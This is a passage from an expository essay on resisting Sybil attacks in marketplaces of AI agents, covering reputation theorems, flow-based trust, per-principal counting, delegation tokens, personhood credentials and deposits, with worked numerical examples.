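A system can therefore avoid Sybils only if everyone has nearly equal resources, it tests all identities at once, and it requires more identities to vouch for a new one than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

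Websites for people have managed with something close to the first condition because nobody has a hundred times as many waking hours as anyone else. With agents, the principals differ in their computing budgets, which vary enormously.

A central authority solves the problem, and a system may depend on one without its designers noticing. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage system that told computers apart partly by their internet addresses and so relied on the organisation that hands out those addresses. A privacy feature proposed for the next generation of addresses would have broken this defence, although the feature had nothing to do with CFS.

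*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have, which is a good guide to where counting is possible. A company that governs every agent in a system can count them. A marketplace with agreed rules can require its members to declare their agents. On public infrastructure with no governing authority, nobody can demand a declaration, and Douceur's result applies in full.

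### No formula is enough by itself

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that the most natural kind of scoring formula cannot discount sybils without knowing who owns them. Tang (2008) gives a short version of the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*.

Ratings can be represented as a graph, with a dot for each participant and an arrow from A to B whenever A has given B a good rating. A reputation function uses this graph to score each participant. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on who the participants are. It is sybilproof if nobody can catch up with a higher-ranked participant by inventing identities and adding arrows from them. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof, except the one that gives everybody the same score.

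Suppose Ben, Cat and Mal have all given Ann a good rating, and Ben has also given one to Mal. Ann ranks above Mal. Mal now creates fake accounts called Ann-2, Ben-2 and Cat-2 and copies the whole pattern of ratings. Ben-2, Cat-2 and Mal give Ann-2 a good rating, and Ben-2 gives one to Mal. Every new rating comes from Mal or one of the fake accounts, so no honest person has to cooperate.

The drawing now has two identical halves with Mal in the middle. A function that uses only the pattern has to give Ann and Ann-2 the same score, because swapping the halves leaves the drawing unchanged. Mal used to rank below Ann but now owns Ann-2, which has the same score as Ann. Any symmetric formula, however complicated, would fail in the same way for any number of people.

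An attacker usually doesn't need to copy an entire community, though an agent could do it in an afternoon. In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) states a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric function fails even if the attacker may add only one identity. Tang gives an example with PageRank, the formula Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links between them. In a network of three pages, the lowest-ranked page scores 0.21. When its owner adds one fake page and removes the link to a competitor, the score rises to 0.41, the highest in the network.

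The theorem doesn't apply to counting by principal, because that method uses information that isn't in the drawing. If the platform knows that Mal owns Ann-2, Ben-2 and Cat-2, it can merge their dots with Mal's before calculating anything. The arrows among the four become Mal's praise for Mal, and the platform ignores them, which leaves the original drawing. It can then apply any symmetric formula to the principals.

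### Scores that depend on who is asking

Asymmetric functions, which score people from one participant's point of view, offer another way out. In the simplest, someone Ann has rated well is one step from her, someone that person has rated well is two steps away, and fewer steps mean more trust. Mal can't get closer to Ann by inventing people, because every path from Ann to Mal's inventions goes through Mal or through a rating that some honest person gave. This function is sybilproof, but it uses very little of the available evidence, since one good rating counts for as much as fifty.

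Maximum flow treats each rating or payment as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust or money involved, and scores a stranger by how much water could run from the asker to the stranger. Post, Shah and Mislove built Bazaar, a reputation system for online marketplaces, on this idea. Suppose a buyer has paid translator A $40, and another of A's customers has paid A $25 and a newcomer, B, $60. The flow from the buyer to B is $25, the width of the narrowest pipe on the way. B's owner could invent fifty customers to widen the connection, but each would have to pay A real money, and the extra flow can't exceed what they pay.

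Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tested this approach on a market where agents buy services over x402, a system for automatic payments. Their data cover 66 million payments by about 163,000 buyers between March and August 2026, with a median payment of one cent. For 813 buyers who later tried a new provider, they measured how often each rating method put that provider at the top of the buyer's list, and how much a cheat would have to spend to get a fake provider there instead.

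Ranking providers by the number of shared customers put the right provider first for 23.2% of the buyers. Putting a fake provider at the top of all 813 lists would have cost $358. The best flow method was almost as accurate, at 22.8%, and the same attack would have cost $8,259, a fifth of everything those buyers had spent. Ranking providers by their total number of customers was much less accurate, at 3.7%. Getting a fake provider into first place in that ranking would have been expensive, because one provider was far ahead of the rest, but getting one into the top 25 would have cost $310.

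These figures measure whether the method predicts what buyers do next, which isn't quite the same as whether a provider is good. The protection is also weaker when a cheat targets a single buyer. Reaching the top of the largest buyer's list would have cost $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. The guarantee assumes that the cheat has never served an honest customer and doesn't own a provider the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a provider that works honestly for a year and then steals. A buyer who hasn't paid anyone yet gets no ratings.

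Another gap in flow methods, which matters for large fleets, is that they limit each identity's score but not the total. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can still gain without limit by collecting a modest score for each of many sybils. In the translation example, B's owner could set up fifty translators and have one fake customer pay all of them. The $25 this customer paid to A would support a score of $25 for each translator, because the method calculates each score separately. A buyer who risked $25 on each translator could lose $1,250.

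Counting by principal closes that gap by giving all fifty translators one score of $25 to share. The two methods work well together because flow limits how much trust a principal can manufacture, and counting prevents the principal from using the same trust fifty times. Systems without an authority have to accept weaker protection. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls its own design "Sybil tolerant" and describes a trade-off between resisting sybils, working without trusted parties and being useful for many purposes.

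### The worked example when the spare has the same owner

Separate records failed in the worked example because the principal could steal through agent 22 and keep operating through a spare, agent 23. That made cheating worth $2,700, compared with $2,000 for honest work.

Now suppose the platform knows that both agents have the same principal, and allows the two together to handle $1,000 of business a period. After the theft it cuts that allowance to nothing for nine periods. Agent 23 still has a clean record, but it has no allowance to work with. Cheating is worth

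800 + 1,900 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 1,997,

so honesty pays again, by $3. The principal would do no better with ten spares.

Under inheritance, a three-period penalty was enough because the principal's other income was also at risk. Counting all of a principal's agents as one party does not put that income at risk, so the penalty has to last as long as it did for a single agent with its own record.

The penalty for a fleet, as under inheritance, should depend on how many agents misbehave. Suppose a principal's ten working agents share a $10,000 allowance and earn $1,000 a period. If the platform froze the whole allowance after a single hijacking, an innocent principal would lose $7,025. If it froze only $1,000 for each agent that stole, the principal would lose $703 per agent, slightly more than the $700 each theft gains, so the rule would deter theft whether one agent stole or all ten did.

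This works only because the limit applies to the principal. If the platform froze agent 22 but didn't change the total, the other nine agents, or an eleventh, could take over its business the next day.

### Wikipedia's bots and Moltbook's crowds

English Wikipedia has dealt with automated accounts for two decades. Its bot policy requires operators to get approval for a task before the bot starts work on it, and approval usually follows a trial run. The bot must use its own account, which must be recognisable as a bot and show who operates it. The operator is responsible for what the bot does.

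A second policy lets Wikipedia editors use several accounts for reasons such as security or privacy, but not to make one person's opinion look like several. An editor who keeps a second account secret, perhaps to edit articles on a sensitive subject, may not use it in votes or debates about policy. Blocks apply to the person, so a blocked editor may not come back under another name.

Wikipedia therefore counts people, not accounts, so running a bot doesn't give its operator a second voice. It still keeps a separate record of each bot's edits, which anyone can look through to see how the bot behaves. An administrator can also stop a faulty bot without blocking the person who wrote it. A small group of trusted volunteers can compare technical traces such as internet addresses to catch secret accounts, but only when they have grounds for suspicion.

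Volunteers can examine bots one task at a time because there are few enough bots. They could not have kept up with Moltbook, the social network for agents, in early 2026. Wiz, a security company that found the site's exposed database, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. This was roughly twice the ratio that the leaked email addresses suggested. Wiz also found that an owner could register any number of agents, and that people could post while posing as agents.

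If each agent gets one vote, an owner with 88 agents could outvote 87 owners with one agent each. Popular posts on Moltbook, which many readers took as a sign of what AI agents collectively think, may have reflected the views of a few people with large fleets. There is no public count of votes from such fleets, so it's hard to say how much they distorted the results.

Moltbook could have counted the owners from its database, as Wiz did, and given each owner one vote. But an owner on Moltbook was just an account on X. The site would have relied on X to tell people apart, much as CFS relied on internet addresses, and anyone who wanted more votes would have opened more X accounts. A platform can also look for accounts funded from the same source, which helps it find principals who don't declare their agents.

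### Who loses when a platform counts principals

Honest principals with many agents lose influence they may deserve. Suppose a hotel chain has fifty hotels, and an agent at each one orders linen from the same supplier and reviews the delivery. A platform that counts the fifty reviews as one discards most of the evidence from fifty real deliveries.

They aren't worth fifty independent reviews either, because the agents probably run on the same model with the same instructions and make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If the errors in n reviews have an average correlation of ρ, the reviews carry as much information as

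n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty reviews are worth 4.6, and no number of reviews is ever worth more than five. A platform that had reason to trust the chain could give it four or five voices. But it shouldn't estimate the correlation from the reviews themselves, since a seller with fifty fake reviewers could easily make them disagree a little.

Giving each principal one voice also treats a chain of fifty hotels the same as a guesthouse with three rooms. That may be right in a vote on the marketplace's rules, where the aim is to keep larger businesses from having more power. But the chain may own each hotel through a separate company, as many firms do for tax or legal reasons. If the platform counts companies, the chain gets fifty voices without lying, while the guesthouse gets one. To avoid this, the platform has to find out who ultimately owns each company,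 which is slow and expensive. It also has to decide whether an employee's agent counts towards the company or the employee. An agent on company business should normally count towards the company, and the employee's own shopping agent should not.

Some agents serve several principals. A shopping service might run one agent program for 10,000 customers. The obvious rule is to attribute each action to the customer the agent is acting for, so that each customer counts as one party and none suffers for what the agent did for someone else. This rule is harder to apply when ten neighbours use one agent to buy heating oil in a single order. If they review the seller, the order is one piece of evidence and should probably count once, but if they take part in a vote, all ten should count.

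Even when every action is attributed to the right principal, the agents' developer may be influencing all of them. If the shopping service programs its agent to favour one supplier, reviews from 10,000 separate customers will favour that supplier too. Each customer runs only one agent, so counting by principal won't reveal the bias. The platform would have to record which product each agent runs on and show how ratings differ between products.

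Linking accounts also reduces people's privacy. Somebody might use one agent to sell furniture and another to ask questions in a forum about an illness. A platform that counts by principal has to store the link between the two, and an employee, a court or a hacker could find it. The platform can count separately in each part of the site, as with Friedman and Resnick's identifiers, but then a cheat gets a fresh start in each part.

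The connection between one principal's agents can leak even if the platform never publishes it. If one agent misbehaves and four others with different names lose some of their privileges in the same minute, anyone watching can guess that all five belong to the same principal. Staggering the restrictions would hide the link better, but it would give the remaining agents time to cheat. A trading platform should probably restrict them all at once and accept the leak, because a few hours can be worth a lot of money there, but a forum can stagger the restrictions.

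### Votes, reviews and trades

Each principal should get one vote in total, whether or not agents cast it. If a principal's fifty agents split thirty to twenty, they add 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other, though most principals will tell all their agents to vote the same way. Banning agents makes more sense where people want to hear from other people, as in a support group. If a platform allows agents but can't find out who owns them, it should give their votes no weight, because at any positive weight, enough agents will decide the result. Votes from agents that pass as human would still be counted.

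In a review system, a seller's own agents should have no weight in that seller's rating, and a buyer's agents should together count as one reviewer of each seller. A buyer who deals with forty sellers can then review all of them without gaining extra influence over any single rating. Accepting reviews only from agents that bought something helps, but it is weak protection when goods are cheap or when the seller is paying itself.

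A platform can't leave a sale out of a total the way it can an opinion, so the useful allowance for trading is the amount of money that all of a principal's agents together may handle at one time. Banning the agents would give up the whole benefit of having them, and ignoring their ratings wouldn't limit how much they could steal. The allowance can grow as the principal completes honest work, so a large firm isn't held to a beginner's limit.

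That limit holds only as long as the principal can't pose as someone else. In the worked example, if agent 23 appears to belong to another person, it keeps its own allowance after the theft, and cheating is worth $2,700 again. A second accepted identity is therefore worth up to $700 to this cheat, so the platform's checks have to make getting one cost more than $700.

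## Proving which principal stands behind an agent

A platform that wants to keep a cheat from getting a second accepted identity has to find out which principal an agent belongs to and whether that principal is already on the platform under another name. Inherited reputation mainly requires the first check, while per-principal counting requires both. Ordinary login systems connect software to accounts well enough, but they don't stop one person from opening five accounts.

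### From a login to a signed request

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. Suppose the principal behind agent 22, the contract translator, wants to offer the agent's services on a marketplace.

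The principal first logs in to an identity provider, an organisation that vouches for its users to other websites. The provider issues an ID token, a signed file with facts about the user. How much the token proves depends on what the provider checked, which may be a passport or only that someone can read a certain email inbox.

Next, the principal registers agent 22 with the same provider. The agent gets its own ID token, containing a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. The principal then signs a delegation token, which contains a digital fingerprint of each of the other two tokens so that nobody can reuse it for a different agent. The delegation token also specifies what agent 22 may do, when the permission expires and where others can check whether the principal has cancelled it. South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce the important limits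 as precise rules, because a language model can misread an instruction in plain English or be tricked.

Agent 22 now has to attach proof to what it does. It could show its token with each request, but anyone who copied the token could do the same. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a safer method in its survey of standards. The agent keeps a secret key and uses it to sign each request, including the address, the time and a number used only once. A thief who copies one signed request can't produce the next one. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to an identity, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. For a reputation record, it should be enough to sign the actions that other people rely on, such as accepting a job, delivering it or posting a review.

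The service receiving the request then checks the proof. *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses (Loosemore, 2026), recommends that the service verify the signature of whoever runs the agent, confirm that the person's permission covers this exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap. If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so they can challenge anything they didn't want. A platform that keeps reputations would also add the result to the principal's record.

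Finally, the principal must be able to cancel the delegation. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the negotiation takes several days, and the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The seller should therefore check again just before the deal becomes binding. Without a central provider that stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce a cancellation. Decentralised systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

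Cancelling a delegation should stop the agent's future actions but keep the principal linked to its past ones. Otherwise the principal could cancel agent 22's delegation after a theft, and nobody would be linked to the bad record.

### Who answers for the agent

A valid delegation shows that a particular account authorised an agent to do certain things. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. An employee might sign a delegation that the employer never allowed. A court may need years to settle that, but a platform can make its own rule that holds the signing account responsible.

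Chan and colleagues treat binding more broadly. An agent could be linked to the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work, the company that employs them both and an insurer that has agreed to cover some of its actions. They compare binding to a car's number plate. A plate identifies the registered owner, who may not have been driving. That is usually enough for a reputation system, because owners who have to answer for their cars are careful about lending them.

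### One account per person, without a name

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way for people to prove that they are real and aren't already using a service, without revealing who they are. The idea resembles Friedman and Resnick's unreplaceable identifiers, except that one credential works for any number of services.

An issuer, such as a government or private organisation, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. If it checks passports, it can keep a list of the passport numbers it has seen without recording which credential went to whom. The applicant creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key secret, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.

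To join a marketplace, the person uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they hold the private key for one of the keys on the list, without revealing which one. Their device also combines the credential with the marketplace's identity to calculate a number called a nullifier. The same credential always produces the same nullifier on that marketplace, so the marketplace will notice if the person tries to join twice. On a forum, the credential produces an unrelated number, so the forum and the marketplace can't use the numbers to discover that they share a member, even if they and the issuer pool their records.

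The marketplace can store the nullifier with every agent the person registers and count all agents with the same nullifier as a single party.

But the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can take part online. Each additional issuer the marketplace accepts lets every principal have another identity there.

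Suppose the marketplace permanently bans any credential whose agents steal. A principal has a credential from every accepted issuer, with a trusted agent ready under each, but only enough customers for one agent at a time. The principal earns the most by stealing under every credential but one, then working honestly under the last. In the worked example, that plan is worth $2,700 with two issuers, $3,365 with three and $4,597 with five, compared with $2,000 for honest work. These sums are far below the $16,000 that someone with unlimited names could make, but the ban fails to deter this principal even with two issuers. The marketplace could accept only one issuer, but it would then turn away everyone who can't or won't use that issuer. It could also ask the issuers to compare their lists, although some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid another.

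| Proposal | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding (Chan and colleagues) | A known person or company stands behind the agent | Whether they ordered the action, or have other identities |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | This account gave this agent these permissions | Whether the same person has other accounts |
| Personhood credentials (Adler and colleagues) | A real person is using this issuer's credential here for the first time | Who the person is, and whether they still control the credential |

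None of the three proves that the agent will behave well. Per-principal counting requires a platform to combine them. For instance, the principal could present a personhood credential when registering and then a delegation for each agent.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

Loosemore reports that some agents that run in cloud browsers now sign their requests. Reid and colleagues recommend markers such as Web Bot Auth, which agents add to the headers of web requests. A signature is much better evidence than the user-agent string at issue between Amazon and Perplexity, because any program can copy a string. But a signature from the company that runs the agent identifies only that company. If a million customers use the same shopping agent, the website still has to find out which customer sent it.

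Payment networks can do more, because a bank already knows each cardholder. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. The merchant and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the purchase for the cardholder. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. These schemes are good for establishing that somebody authorised a payment but less useful for counting people, since one person can have several cards. Adler and colleagues also note that virtual cards get around card checks. Loosemore doesn't know whether the approach will also work for benefits, health or housing.

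Services that prove a human is behind an account are older than those that check agents. Worldcoin, which scans people's irises, had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, and British Columbia was already issuing a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues propose. Several governments have restricted Worldcoin over its handling of data, and some later lifted the restrictions. Among the companies that check agents, Otsuka and colleagues describe Vouched, which extends the identity checks that banks make on customers to software, and HUMAN Security, which helps websites tell authorised agents from malicious bots. They find that products in this market use incompatible credentials, so a proof from one may not work with another.

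The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still working out what an agent's identity should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, which included an exploratory session called AUDIT on how agents use delegated authority and how others can trace what they did. In another session, the groups responsible for OAuth and for the identity of running programs discussed a long-standing confusion between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Reputation systems have to resolve this, because if an identifier refers to the software, 10,000 customers who use the same shopping agent will share one record.

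A draft submitted to one of those groups would give each agent a credential that also identifies its owner. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security section still read "TODO Security". The payments company Block has used the underlying technology in production, so the basic parts work. Reid and colleagues think the main thing missing is an issuer that everyone trusts. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates automatically, but nobody has the funding or standing to do the same for agents.

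### A business that recommends itself

Reid and colleagues describe how one agent could fake a trusted counterparty by registering many identities that vouch for one another and build up clean histories. When another company's agent looks one of them up, it finds what seems to be a popular business with many independent endorsements, and any real complaint gets lost among the praise.

One suggested control is proof of personhood, which gives each human at most one root credential. A second, principal binding, lets others see when several agents have the same principal. A third, behavioural detection, looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar activity or technical details.

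Proof of personhood and binding depend on each other. If each person has one credential but nobody connects it to their agents, fake endorsements still look independent. A cheat can also invent twenty principals instead of twenty agents if every agent has a principal but nobody checks that the principals are different people. With both controls, the reputation system can disregard endorsements that lead back to one principal. Behavioural detection is a fallback for agents that don't take part, and it will probably get weaker as agents become better at varying their behaviour. According to Reid and colleagues, no deployed reputation system had the identity infrastructure needed to resist sybils as of August 2026.

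### Rented people and shell companies

A cheat who can obtain other people's credentials can again create fake counterparties. Adler and colleagues worry about "authentication farms", where people use their credentials to open accounts and then hand the accounts to bots. Bot operators have long paid people a fraction of a cent per puzzle to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

Somebody who never plans to use a marketplace has nothing to lose there, like the owner of a dormant account, and may lend their credential cheaply. Unlinkability makes this worse, because the same person can lend the credential for use once on each of fifty services, and a ban on one is invisible to the others. A farm of borrowed credentials may be detectable when many supposedly separate people use the same devices or payment accounts.

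The best remedy is probably to make holders prove regularly that they are still the person who enrolled. Honest holders can renew in a few minutes, but a cheat has to pay the lender to turn up every time. In the worked example, a fee of about $63 for each period of probation would make a spare identity unprofitable, though many people would turn up for less. Adler and colleagues also note that it is difficult to check who holds a credential without invading their privacy. They suggest that some issuers simply make credentials expire quickly.

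A principal can also hide behind companies. An entry in a company register proves that the company exists, but the same person may own fifty others. Shared directors, addresses or bank accounts can reveal the connection. A platform could require each company to name a responsible human with a personhood credential, then count all of that person's companies together. A cheat would then have to hire a front person for each company, which is still worthwhile if each hire costs less than the $700 that a second identity can be worth. The rule would also wrongly combine the unrelated clients of a lawyer who serves as a director for many firms.

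### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

Someone who steals agent 22's secret key can sign requests that pass every check. The principal may notice jobs that nobody ordered, or the platform may see requests from an unfamiliar place. Many companies would have trouble finding out which agent was responsible. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

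One way to protect a key is to keep it in a vault, a separate service that makes requests for the agent. An attacker who takes over the agent has no key to copy, and the principal can cut off the agent's access immediately. But the attacker can still have the agent send requests, which the vault will carry out. Otsuka and colleagues stress that authentication establishes who is connected, not what they will do next. A valid signature is therefore good evidence of whose agent made a request, but it doesn't reliably show that the principal wanted the result. The platform still has to decide how far to believe a principal who claims to be the victim, which raises the same difficulties as it did under inherited reputation.

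### Sub-agents

Suppose agent 22 hires another agent to check legal terms, and that agent hires a third to search a paid database. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens that list the user and the acting agent separately, so that a service can tell who authorised the request and which agent made it. This works for one step, but as of their April survey, no production-ready standard let every service on a longer chain trace a request back to the person who started it. The database company would see that the third agent had valid permission from the second, but might have no way to find out whose money it was spending.

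The usual safeguard is that an agent can't pass on more permissions than it has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can enforce this. But the rule doesn't limit the total across all of a principal's agents. If agent 22 may spend $1,000 and authorises ten helpers to spend up to $1,000 each, no helper has more permission than agent 22, but together they can spend $10,000. To prevent this, the services have to deduct every purchase from one shared budget while the agents are working. One system in the survey, Bounded Agents, keeps a history and budget for each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

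Cancelling permission is also more complicated when agents share helpers. In a system called VERA, removing one link in a chain of permissions doesn't disable a helper that still has valid permission by another route. If two principals use the same terminology checker, one can withdraw its permission without ending the other's access. The checker's later work should then count only towards the reputation of the principal who still uses it.

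Even if every permission was valid, records can fail when agents from different organisations interact, because each company logs what its own agents did and nobody can join the logs together after an incident. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities and a common log that reveals tampering, with each company signing the entries for its own agents. Signing prevents a company from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that an entry is true. Without such a log, a platform can refuse requests from chains it can't trace, or hold responsible the last principal it can identify.

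### Agents that look like their owners

Many agents never present any proof of who is behind them. An agent that works in its owner's browser, as Comet's Assistant does, can look to the website like an ordinary logged-in customer. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human clicked the button. Activity at all hours may suggest an agent, but some people also keep odd hours, and a careful agent can avoid this pattern.

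Inherited reputation makes it less important to tell an agent from its owner, because the agent's conduct goes on the owner's record either way. Per-principal counting also still works if each person has only one account. Failing to tell them apart is a serious problem only for platforms that want to rate agents separately or keep them out.

Since the service can't rely on detecting the agent, Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself, with spending caps, a way to undo mistakes and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything serious. The confirmation has to reach the person outside the browser, or the agent could click on that too. Otsuka and colleagues describe a protocol that sends the request to a device the user has registered, but they don't think human approval can keep up with agents. South and colleagues add that people who get too many requests start approving them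 without reading. Confirmation is therefore best kept for rare, expensive or irreversible actions.

### People who can't enrol

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. A platform can easily miss this problem because people who can't enrol never appear in its data. To detect it, the platform would have to look at who gives up during registration, or ask organisations that work with the people it may be excluding.

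Other routes have weaknesses too. For example, existing members can vouch for an applicant, but someone with several separate circles of friends may get a credential through each of them. A platform that accepts more routes in order to be fair also gives people more ways to get a spare identity. It could admit people with weaker proof on a smaller allowance, which is better than shutting them out but still penalises them for something they can't help.

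People can lose a credential along with their phone. If the issuer kept no record of who holds which credential, it can't tell which one to cancel, and issuing a replacement immediately could leave one person with two. Quick expiry also helps here, since the person has to wait for a replacement only until the old credential expires.

### Accountability and anonymity

People who lose money to an agent need somebody to pursue. Chan and colleagues give the example of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by making music with AI and streaming it through fake accounts. Bots can also harm public debate. Adler and colleagues cite the nearly 18 million bot-generated comments sent to the US communications regulator during its 2017 decision on net neutrality. Both schemes would have been much harder if every account had been traceable to one accountable person.

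But the same links can expose people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Flanagan thinks agents increase this risk, because instructions to an agent reveal more than a browsing history does. Visits to airline websites suggest that someone wants to travel, while their instructions to an agent might also reveal a medical condition, a spending limit and a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If services can connect all of a person's agents, they can build a detailed picture of that person's life.

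Personhood credentials avoid much of this conflict, since a platform can count and ban people without identifying them. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. But a dissident who has to collect the credential from a hostile government may still fear being identified despite the cryptography, and the government could refuse to issue it. Websites can still track people through their browsers.

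Even a voluntary scheme puts pressure on people who stay out of it. Adler and colleagues expect others to suspect unverified agents, and strangers may likewise distrust an agent whose principal declines to attach a name to it. A forum for abuse survivors might reasonably accept some fake accounts rather than ask members to verify themselves.

Anonymous credentials also limit accountability. The most a platform can do to an unnamed principal is ban them. That is enough for votes and reviews, but not for an agent that manages people's savings, because victims can't sue a principal they can't identify. Such cases need an intermediary that can release the name, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. But hackers would have reason to target the intermediary's files, and courts or governments could force it to break its promises of secrecy. Principals with good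 reason to fear either kind of exposure will stay anonymous, and platforms that want their business will have to accept that.

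## Limiting losses when the principal is unknown

Even when principals stay anonymous, a market can limit how much strangers lose to their agents. It can require a deposit that is forfeited if the agent cheats, or it can cap how much its members risk on agents they have little reason to trust.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit is money that an agent or its principal locks up and forfeits if someone establishes misconduct. It works without identifying the person responsible, because a cheat who changes names still loses the money.

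In the worked example, a principal with a spare identity ready gains $700 by stealing $800 instead of earning the usual $100. Forfeiting a $700 deposit would cancel that gain.

This assumes that locking up money costs nothing. If it costs 5% a period, a deposit of D leaves an honest principal with 100 − 0.05D and a thief with 800 − D. These are equal when

0.95D = 700, so D ≈ 737.

Gatta and colleagues derive the same threshold in general form. They treat it as a rough guide because it compares only one period's income and ignores the business a cheat loses later. A principal with a spare identity ready loses no later business, so the comparison is complete in this case.

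The deposit can be smaller if customers also make someone who cheats rebuild their reputation. If a thief must wait five periods before a new name earns anything, stealing gains them only $270, so a deposit of about that size is enough. In one set of simulations by Gatta and colleagues, a cheat could take 70% of the business but then had to start again under a new name. A deposit of 30% was enough to make honesty the better choice.

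Deposits should grow with the amount of business. An agent that handled $10,000 with a deposit of $737 could steal $8,000. Gatta and colleagues therefore make the deposit a fixed share of the money the agent handles. This also removes any advantage from splitting the business among sybils, since ten agents that handle $1,000 each need the same total deposit as one agent that handles $10,000.

### What honest newcomers pay

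At 5% a period, locking up $737 costs an honest principal about $37 out of every $100 in fees. An honest career is then worth $1,263 at the start, close to the $1,260 it was worth with nine unpaid periods of probation. Under both methods, starting again has to cost about $737, or cheats would do it.

Deposits work much better than probation for short-lived agents. An agent that works for three periods earns nothing under a nine-period probation. With a deposit, it earns $300, pays about $111 for locking up the money, and gets the deposit back. The deposit also deters an agent from stealing on its last day, when it no longer needs a good reputation, as long as the market holds the money until the last client has checked the work.

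The market could reduce the burden by investing the deposits and paying interest on them, which Gatta and colleagues suggest. If that cut the cost to 1% of the deposit per period, the deposit would fall to $707 and cost about $7 per period.

But some people can't raise the money, and others can borrow it only at a high interest rate. For someone who pays 12.5% a period, the necessary deposit is $800, and locking it up costs the whole $100 fee, so even an honest person will stay away. Gatta and colleagues also prove that a larger deposit never makes a consistently honest provider spend more on quality, and can make it spend less, because each extra dollar of business is worth less to the provider. A market should therefore require no larger a deposit than it needs to prevent theft.

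### Who decides that an agent cheated

Somebody has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, and proposals often leave this part for later. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), for example, suggests that agents could lock up computing time instead of money, but leaves the detailed design of enforcement to future work.

Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in February 2026, the client pays into escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the payment or refund it. This suits a job like translation, but not one where the agent has to spend the client's money, because that money can't stay in escrow. Using an evaluator is also too expensive for small jobs. Ramji and colleagues point out that evaluators' fees and minimums of around $1 are far larger than the typical one-cent payment between agents.

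Evaluators also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of all thefts, the deposit in the worked example has to double to $1,400, which is more than the agent handles. If they also wrongly convict an honest agent in one period out of fifty, that agent loses another $28 a period on average.

Some wrong decisions will be deliberate. A thief would pay an evaluator almost the whole deposit for a favourable verdict, and where nobody knows who owns which agent, the evaluator may belong to the thief. Clients can protect themselves by choosing an evaluator they already trust, but a newcomer may not know one. Clients also have a reason to complain about good work if they receive the forfeited deposit. Destroying the deposit instead would remove that reason, but the victims of real thefts would get nothing.

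### Trust that runs out

A market doesn't need a judge if each buyer decides whom to trust and how much. The flow methods for scoring strangers work this way, but a buyer using them could still lose $1,250 to fifty translators with the same hidden owner. To limit such losses without finding the owner, the market has to treat trust as something that buyers use up.

The amount they can lose then depends on a cut, which is a set of links whose removal would leave no route from one group to another. The capacity of a cut is the total capacity of its links. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example with two honest agents, A and C, and a cheat called B who runs four sybils. Only two links lead from the honest agents to B's side, each with a capacity of 10, so they form a cut with a capacity of 20.

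Even if B gives the links among the sybils a capacity of 1,000, or creates a thousand more sybils, every route from A or C to any of them still crosses one of the same two links. If each payment uses up capacity until the payer confirms that the work was good, A and C together never have more than 20 at risk, whichever of B's identities they pay.

In *Bazaar* (2011), Post, Shah and Mislove adapted this approach from an earlier system that limited unwanted messages. They wanted to prevent frauds like that of an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, invented good feedback for them and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

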